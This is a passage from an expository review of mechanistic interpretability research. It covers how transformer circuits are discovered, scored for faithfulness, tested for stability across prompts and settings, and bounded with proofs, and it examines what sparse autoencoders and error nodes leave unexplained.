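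Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between individual prompts, which the average conceals.

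Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things, as a toy model shows. Researchers had compiled a program into a small transformer, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model computed what proportion of the characters so far were the letter x. One of its edges carried only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by zeroing, which destroys the position information, but not if its value is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct answer with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

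Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They suggest ablating with zeros to explain why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, and with averages over similar sentences to explain which name it chooses, since those averages preserve the information that a name should come next. The analyst is again choosing a contrast, but here can do so without noticing. The choice of contrast doesn't account for all the variation, because changing the order in which percentages are calculated doesn't address a different interesting question.

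### Testing what the parts are supposed to compute

A faithful circuit may contain the right parts even if the analyst misunderstands what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both the choice of parts and the explanation of what they do. The analyst states what each part computes, then replaces its activation with one from another input. The two activations should be interchangeable if the statement is true. Parts that supposedly don't matter can take their activations from any input. If the whole hypothesis is right, these replacements should preserve the behaviour.

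Suppose an analyst claims that h1 and h2 encode whether x1 is 1, and that nothing else affects the decision. On (1,1), we can then replace h1 and h2 only with their values on inputs where x1 = 1, but we can replace h3 and h4 with their values on any input. The network still outputs yes every time. A second analyst names the same units but claims that they encode whether at least one input is 1. We can then replace h1 and h2 with their values on (0,1), which are 0, and the network can output no. Ordinary faithfulness gives both analysts the same score because they chose the same circuit.

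The full method treats every path from input to output separately, so a component can receive different replacements on different paths. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

### Ranking the methods

*MIB* compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks: choosing between names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It tests them on GPT-2 small and three larger models, up to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

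The benchmark then calculates two numbers from the faithfulness f at each size. The first is the area under f, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between f and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. Leaving out the negative name movers might push f above 1, which would improve the first number and worsen the second. The first number is the right one for finding what helps the model get the right answer, and the second is for finding the model's whole procedure.

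The table gives the distance from the full model (lower is better) for the task with two names. The last column is from a model trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, a score of 1 means a method ranks every true edge above all other edges, and about 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
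| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG did best on average over all the tasks. Methods that select whole nodes did poorly, probably because selecting a node includes all its outgoing edges. The learned-mask method finds a circuit by optimisation, adjusting a number for every edge to preserve the behaviour with few edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues take a similar approach in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*.

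Surprisingly, actually patching each edge did worse on Qwen than estimating the same effects from gradients. According to the benchmark paper, this may be because patching is slow and was therefore run on too few examples. Patching also tests each edge separately, the paper notes, so it can mispredict the effect of removing many together. On the known circuit, patching scored worse than random ranking, and EAP-IG, the best method on average, scored slightly below plain EAP. Doing well at reproducing a model's behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee doing well at identifying the right edges.

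Circuits found by ablating with contrasting inputs beat those found by ablating with averages or optimal constants, but this comparison also needs care because the benchmark used contrasting inputs to score the circuits. As with the toy transformer, a method does better when the test matches it.

### Why nobody can promise the smallest circuit

Ideally, an analyst would find the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. GPT-2 small's edges can form 2³²⁴⁹¹ circuits, which is too many to test one by one. An algorithm might still find the smallest without testing most of them, as is often possible in other large searches.

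*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many precise versions of this problem for networks made of MLP layers. It proves that many of them are intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help. An earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), argued that a related task remains hard, and can't be approximated, even without the usual practical obstacles.

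These results are about the worst case. They mean that a fast method which always finds the smallest circuit is very unlikely to exist, so practical methods have to rely on shortcuts. The circuits in trained language models may still be easier to find, since training may produce networks with structure that helps the search.

A shortcut that removes units one at a time can stop at a circuit that isn't the smallest, even though nothing more can be removed from it. Suppose unit a adds 2 to a score, units b and c add 1 each, and the network outputs yes when the score is above 1.5. An algorithm that tries a first will remove it, because b and c still supply 2. It then has to keep both b and c, although a alone would have been enough. An analyst who reports a circuit's size should therefore specify whether the circuit is the smallest possible or only one from which nothing more could be removed.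 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated discovery with provable guarantees, which could at least make such claims exact.

### Models and behaviours with published circuits

As of late 2026, researchers have found the widest range of detailed circuits in GPT-2 small. These include circuits for choosing names, later years and gendered pronouns, matching verbs to subjects, and recalling countries and categories. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adds circuits for closing brackets and for induction, both built from learned features. Researchers have also described circuits in detail in even smaller models, such as a four-layer transformer without MLPs that completes descriptions of Python functions.

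The name circuit is now so well known that rediscovering it is a poor test for automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of attention head and refers to published work on them. An agent built on such a model could give the right answer from memory.

For larger models, circuits often consist of edges whose roles nobody has worked out, as with the *MIB* circuits for science questions in Llama 3.1. Attribution graphs explain more about what the parts do, but only for one prompt at a time. Anthropic has used them on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated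 and extended the method.

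## Would another analyst find the same circuit?

A published circuit usually comes from a single set of prompts and settings. A second analyst who studies the same behaviour in the same model may write different prompts, estimate effects differently or keep a different number of edges. If the two circuits share few edges, some of those edges may have been included because of estimation error and play no real part in the behaviour.

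### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that circuit discovery is a problem of statistical estimation. Patching an edge e has an exact effect S(e, x, x_corr) on a given clean prompt x and corrupted prompt x_corr. But a behaviour covers many prompts, so the quantity an analyst wants is the population effect:

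μₑ = the mean of S(e, x, x_corr) over all the prompt pairs that belong to the behaviour

Nobody can run every such pair, so analysts average the effects over a sample and then use a rule to choose the circuit, such as keeping the 200 edges with the largest average effects.

The bootstrap is a standard way to check how much a result depends on the sample. The analyst draws 1,000 prompts at random from a dataset of 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then runs the whole discovery procedure on the new dataset, and repeats both steps perhaps 100 times.

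Researchers mostly compare the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two ten-edge circuits that share six edges contain 14 different edges between them, so they score 6/14, or about 0.43. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 28-edge one scores only 10/28, or about 0.36.

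### Where the variation comes from

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between inputs. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on two tasks, choosing a name and choosing a later year. With this exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP therefore adds approximation error to the variation between inputs.

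The first kind of variation can be harmless, although they see it as a warning sign. In the four-unit network, setting h1 to zero lowers the score by 1 on the two inputs where x1 is 1 and doesn't change it on the other two. The mean effect and the standard deviation are both 0.5, even though the network does exactly the same arithmetic every time. Averaging over many prompts also makes the estimate of the mean much more precise. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 per cent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 3.2 per cent if the two are equal.

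That is precise enough to find the edges with large effects, but not to rank edges whose effects are nearly equal. If the 200th and 201st edges have mean effects of 0.0101 and 0.0100, a new sample can easily reverse their order. When many edges have effects close to the cut-off, a tiny change in the estimates changes which edges are selected, and so produces a different circuit.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG, the version of EAP with averaged gradients, on 100 bootstrap datasets. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, and added subject-verb agreement as a third task. Pairs of circuits from the bootstrap datasets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The low bootstrap score is odd because, for a simple mean, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh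 samples of the same size. Some other difference between the datasets may have contributed. The Llama circuits were less stable than those of GPT-2 small.

Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit more than changing the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the method with a central circuit for each task. On the task with years, one configuration produced a circuit of ten edges, only three of which were among the central circuit's 28. On the task with names, another produced nine edges, only one of which was among the central circuit's six. But each of the seven circuits for names gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

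Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that the index weights every edge equally, so a circuit could score low even if its core edges are stable and only minor ones change from sample to sample.

### A steadier estimate, and the effect of wording

Some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG combines its gradients. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replace this calculation with a method they call CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step of the path between the two prompts by the change in activation during that step, then adds the results.

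Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second. The output rises one for one with the activation in the first half and does not depend on it in the second, so the true effect is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.5, by the total change in activation, 4, and gets 2. CEAP multiplies the gradient in each half by the change in activation in that half and adds the results, which gives 1 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's underlying measure always ranks the branches in the same order as actual patching would, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

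Both methods were tested on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, using four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits CEAP found from different sets overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and they matched the full model about equally well. Better estimation can therefore remove some of the disagreement between circuits.

The circuit an analyst finds can depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared circuits across templates, the sentence patterns used to generate prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

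An average over both groups can then misdescribe each of them. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.6 on all of them. Their means are 0.5 and 0.6, so an analyst who can keep only one edge picks the second, although the first matters more on half the prompts. Averaging probably helps to explain why Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing fairly harmless. They compared circuits from whole datasets, which can hide differences that are obvious between single sentences.

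Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, which covers a few tasks and a limited set of templates, and low overlap between two circuits doesn't establish that the model uses two procedures. They give one practical example of the risk in applying one sentence's circuit to another, in which patching a circuit from one sentence to encourage a plural verb made the model favour a singular verb in a different sentence. Training models with few connections didn't solve the problem. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, circuits for different wordings overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks.

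A third kind of variation, between prompts, turned out to be mostly harmless. Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit that is faithful on average may score badly on single prompts. But the score is a percentage of the full model's effect, so it exaggerates errors when that effect is small. If the full model's output shifts by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3, the circuit scores 300 per cent. If the shifts are 4 and 3, it scores 75 per cent, although its absolute error is five times as large. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly shifted.

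### Different edges, similar performance

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. They used a word-copying task in which the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The rule was the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each drew words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and the fifth was a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models. Three runs per model in each condition produced 75 circuits.

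The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights). Overlap was low even within a band because ACDC picked many different edges each time it ran on a fresh sample.

These differences had little effect on performance. A circuit from one sample did as well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy ratios from 0.99 to 1.02. Makou and colleagues also took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges that had appeared in only one. In the largest model, these added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. They call this pattern "phantom specialization". There were exceptions. In the same model, circuits from the two bands of more common words reached only 71.7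 per cent on the rarer words, while circuits from the rarer words reached 92.1 per cent on the more common ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger.

To check that their test could detect specialisation where it existed, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations in six of the models confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

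The way researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, and accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved than when they kept only the common ones. A circuit that seems to work under the looser test may depend on connections outside it.

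### When the analyst's settings vary

In Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the data hardly change but the analyst does.

Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (choosing a name) the same and varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the faithfulness measure, the cut-off and the sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and set the analysis plan in advance. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the cut-off rule. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges.

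Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, naming the main layers involved and how widely the behaviour was spread. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Standardising the measure of faithfulness reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4 per cent. The analyst's sample of prompts had very little effect.

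Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, 27.1 per cent of pairs differed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, but two analysts would still name different layers in more than a quarter of cases. Without the control for size, random circuits had looked more stable than discovered ones, because a large random circuit touches every component and so always yields the same statement.

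The four studies measured different things:

| Study | What varied | Method | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap samples of prompts | EAP-IG | 0.56 on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Wording, with one circuit per prompt | CEAP | Almost 0 between two groups of templates |
| Makou and colleagues | Samples of words and how common they were | ACDC | 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model |
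| Mahale | The analyst's settings | Several attribution methods | 0.04 for the median pair |

The sharpest conflict is between the last two. Makou and colleagues hold that different circuits can implement one mechanism. Mahale replies that circuits for choosing a name are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts about whether they got the answer right, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.015. (A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.)

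This is weaker evidence against Makou and colleagues than it seems. Their circuits for the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But those circuits were right about 88 to 96 per cent of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so their kappa might have been low too. Two circuits could also share a main mechanism and still fail on different prompts, because each leaves out different minor edges and receives different corrupted values in their place.

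The quality of the circuits also differed. About a third of Mahale's had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size. Makou and colleagues chose one cut-off per model to keep circuits both small and faithful. They also report that EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15 per cent accuracy in the four larger models at sizes where ACDC did well. Some of Mahale's settings also change what is being tested. Miller and colleagues had shown that different ablations can test different contrasts, and circuits found for different contrasts needn't match. Mahale's result is a good reason to distrust a circuit whose settings the analyst hasn't justified, but it comes from one model and one task, and it doesn't show how many mechanisms the model has.

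### Keeping the edges that survive

If settings matter this much, an analyst could try many of them and keep what survives. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs:

1. Build one attribution graph for a prompt.
2. Prune it several times, each time with a different pair of cut-offs, one for nodes and one for edges.
3. Give each edge a stability score, the fraction of the pruned graphs that contain it.
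4. Call the edge core if its score is 1, contingent if it is at least 0.5 but below 1, and noise if it is below 0.5.

Parekh pairs strict cut-offs for nodes with loose ones for edges, and loose cut-offs for nodes with strict ones for edges, to avoid producing a nested series of pruned graphs. If each graph contained the next smaller one, the core would be the smallest graph and the other runs would add nothing. With nine such pairs, the pruned graphs overlapped by about a third in both models tested, Gemma 2 with two billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion. The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined, yet its edges carried 81 per cent of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89 per cent in Llama.

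Parekh then tested the core by patching its nodes on 20 prompts. Each test replaced the nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching every node in the combined graphs gave 34.2. The core clearly contains nodes that affect the answer. Strangely, though, the nodes chosen to match the core's influence did worse than random ones, which suggests that either the matching was flawed or influence in the graph is a poor guide to the effect of patching.

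The test also does not check individual edges, because it patches nodes. In a separate analysis with three pairs of cut-offs, the rank correlation between an edge's stability score and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. An edge in the combined graph can have only three possible scores in this analysis, and the many ties that result make a high correlation harder to reach. Even so, the result gives little support for treating an edge as unimportant because its stability score is low.

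The four-unit network shows why the label "noise" can mislead. On the input (1,1), h3 survives a cut-off of 96 per cent but not one of 95. It therefore counts as noise if the cut-offs are 90, 95 and 96 per cent, because it survives only one of the three, but as core if they are 96, 97 and 98 per cent, because it survives them all. Its effect is exactly 0.1 in both cases. Parekh acknowledges that the scores hold only for the chosen set of cut-offs, and found that edges present in all 25 pruned graphs had about 70 times the average influence of edges present in only one. The tiers therefore sort edges largely by the size of their effect, and an edge labelled noise can have an effect that is small but certain.

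Requiring an edge to appear in every run can also discard redundant parts. If ACDC keeps h1 in half its runs and h2 in the other half, neither belongs to the core, and the core alone can't produce a yes. Something similar may have happened in Makou and colleagues' largest model, where the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of it.

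### Comparing a circuit with chance

A biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time, so stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct. A null test compares the circuit with what an analyst would expect if the search had found nothing. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every discovered circuit beat all 100. Another random circuit of that size would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

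Random circuits are a weak baseline because their edges may not connect the input to the output. The four-unit network has eight edges, which give 28 possible two-edge circuits. Only four of these form a path from input to output, and only two give the right decision on every input when the other edges are set to zero. A circuit can therefore outperform most random ones just by connecting the input to the output. Random circuits that also form complete paths would be a harder test.

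In 2024, Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues note that these tests take the circuit as given, so they don't measure whether the search would find it again. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests that require them to be both sufficient and necessary. Circuits should also be tested on different prompts from those used to find them, because otherwise they score better for fitting chance features of the sample.

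Méloux and colleagues also warn of "dead salmon" artefacts. The name comes from a brain-imaging demonstration in which Craig Bennett and colleagues showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the analysis tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Circuit searches can make the same error. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges mattered to a behaviour, testing each one with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them.

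A useful control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. A method that keeps the 200 highest-ranked edges will return 200 edges for an untrained network too. If analysts can explain that circuit just as convincingly, their explanation of the trained network's circuit is not evidence that training produced the mechanism.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

More data would reduce sampling error, but analysts might still disagree about the circuit. An explanation is non-identifiable if rival explanations would satisfy the same criteria even with unlimited data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

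Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and compared them with the network's activations. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while the other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both fitted the activations perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

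Some of this abundance comes from permissive criteria. In the four-unit network, any set of units that includes h1 or h2 gives the right decision on all four inputs when the other units are set to zero. Twelve of the 16 possible sets are therefore perfect circuits, but most contain units that could be removed. Only {h1} and {h2} have no removable units, and both fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed.

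An analyst can report both "h1 is enough for a yes" and "h2 is enough for a yes", since both are true. The competing interpretations are harder to reconcile. The two XOR algorithms involve different intermediate steps, so an analyst who says that the network carries out only one of them needs evidence that the criteria don't provide. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would settle such cases, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account for using one more node.

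An explanation may not need to be unique. If it is only meant to help someone predict or control what the network does, several explanations may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions in different terms. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's output. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, because two explanations can agree on every tested output and still describe different steps.

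As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. When a network was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, after which there was no clear change. Large language models are much wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these small experiments which effect would dominate.

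## Is what a circuit leaves out really noise?

Any circuit an analyst chooses leaves out most of the network. Parekh's method labels 73 per cent of the edges in the combined graphs "noise" because they survive too few cut-offs, but this doesn't show what thousands of discarded edges do together.

Suppose we add 1,000 connections to the four-unit network, each of which moves the score up or down by 0.002. An analyst who tests them one at a time will discard them all. If their signs are random and independent, most of them cancel, and the typical total shift (the standard deviation) is 0.002 · √1,000, or about 0.06. The original scores are 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, all at least 0.4 from the threshold of 0.5, so a shift of 0.06 won't change any decision. But if all the signs agree, the total shift is 2, which can turn a no into a yes.

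The signs don't have to agree completely. If the average correlation between two contributions is r, the typical shift becomes

0.002 · √(1,000 · (1 + 999r))

A correlation of 0.1 gives a typical shift of about 0.64, ten times the shift for independent signs and enough to change decisions. Yet a correlation that weak between two tiny effects would be easy to miss. Calling the remainder noise is therefore a claim about how its parts combine, and knowing the size of each part isn't enough to test that claim.

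### Assuming the worst about the remainder

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences.

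Each proof consists of a program that calculates a figure from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. To shorten the calculation, Gross and colleagues use their explanation of the head and assume that anything it leaves out takes the value most harmful to accuracy.

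We can do the same for the four-unit network. Suppose an explanation includes only h1 and h2, so it predicts a score of 0 or 2. If we can show that everything else contributes between −0.2 and 0.2, we can guarantee that all four decisions are right. If we can only show that it contributes between −1 and 1, a predicted score of 0 might really be 1. We can then guarantee only the two decisions where x1 is 1, or 50 per cent, although the network hasn't changed.

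| What the program checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Fewer still, assuming the worst about the smaller numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof works because if a model of this kind is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Checking the attention scores with the method that needs the least computation lowered the guarantee to 31.6 per cent.

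Errors with no apparent structure are a large part of the problem. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this pattern had a strength of about 7,440, and the next strongest had about 15. They removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices, and what was left looked like noise. The product of these leftovers could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85.

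A short proof has to avoid that multiplication, though. If we know only the overall size of each leftover matrix, we have to allow for the errors lining up at every step, and the guaranteed limit becomes 2,732 instead of 1.85. A more careful method lowered the limit to 5.67, but a faster version of it gave 97.

So a weak guarantee isn't evidence that the remainder does harm. In this case the errors hardly build up, but nobody has a short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that often none exists, and they suggest looking for guarantees about typical cases instead. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on how networks learn similarly emphasises accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. An average-case argument is much easier to make, but it usually needs some assumption about how the errors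 are related, and that relationship is in doubt.

The proofs are still useful for comparing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend them because proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for models whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. But they tested only one-layer models on a toy task and never found a much shorter way to check the copying step.

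### A black box that computed an integral

Sometimes the part of a network that nobody has explained has a simple structure. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had identified the inputs and outputs of the MLP in such models, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

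The model represents a number a by waves, cos(ka) and sin(ka), for a few values of k. In the main model, the values of k are 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59. Averaging the representations of the two inputs, a and b, produces waves in k(a + b)/2, but the output needs waves in k(a + b), so the MLP has to double the frequency.

Each of its 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency, with its own phase φ (a shift along the wave). Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase at which a neuron writes its output is almost exactly twice the phase at which it reads its input, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons for one frequency therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

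∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here c is a possible answer, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as when estimating an area by adding up rectangles. Together, the hundreds of weights that seemed to need recording separately carry out a single procedure for numerical integration.

The neurons' total differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. As with the attention scores, the proof can't fully account for errors that cancel each other out. They also trained the model from 151 random starts. In 100 of these models, every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency, and within those 100 the measured errors were below 10 per cent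 for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

This explanation also leaves a small remainder. For most neurons, the main frequency accounts for more than 96 per cent of the variation in the input. The rest may still matter, because the main mechanism has a weakness. Its signal for the right answer is multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of numbers. At frequency 12, for example, the signal falls to about 3 per cent of its full strength when the two numbers differ by 32.

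The model's actual logits didn't show this weakness as strongly as they should have. A formula with the weakening factor explained 86 per cent of their variance, while a formula without it explained 98 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, much weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It contributes roughly

−(π/2) · cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When the main signal disappears, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer most strongly where the main mechanism fails. The other main frequencies also help, because they are weak for different pairs. An analyst who kept only the largest wave in each neuron would describe most of the computation correctly but miss one reason it is reliable.

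### The error left by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also leave something out, because in practice they never reconstruct a layer's activations exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this error has structure, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear regression to predict the error from the original activation, then tested it on about 97,000 held-out activations.

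The regression explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size, and 15 to 72 per cent of the error itself, including its direction. We would expect this if the dictionary lacks a feature, because the missing feature's direction will appear in the error whenever the feature is present.

Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part. But in the middle layers, the part that neither the autoencoder nor the regression could explain stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues think this part contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the predictable part. That difference is modest and comes from a single pair of autoencoders.

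When Engels and colleagues inserted a reconstruction into the model, its predictions got worse. Adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. So a remainder that linear regression cannot predict may still matter to the model's output.

The source of the error is still unclear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists rare features, features spread over several layers, structure that isn't sparse, and imperfect fitting as possible sources. It also notes that researchers have used "dark matter" for several different quantities, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

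Even an error of zero wouldn't show that the features are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct activations that all lie along one line. For example, a dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reconstruct the activation (6, 0) by using 5 of each, though neither direction is the one the network uses. Ablating the second feature leaves (3, 4), which points in a direction that none of the original activations had.

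### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, error nodes represent what the transcoder misses. They make the replacement model behave exactly like the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the one input on which the analyst calculated the errors. The perfect match is therefore not evidence for the explanation. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so an analyst who traces an influence back to one cannot trace it any further.

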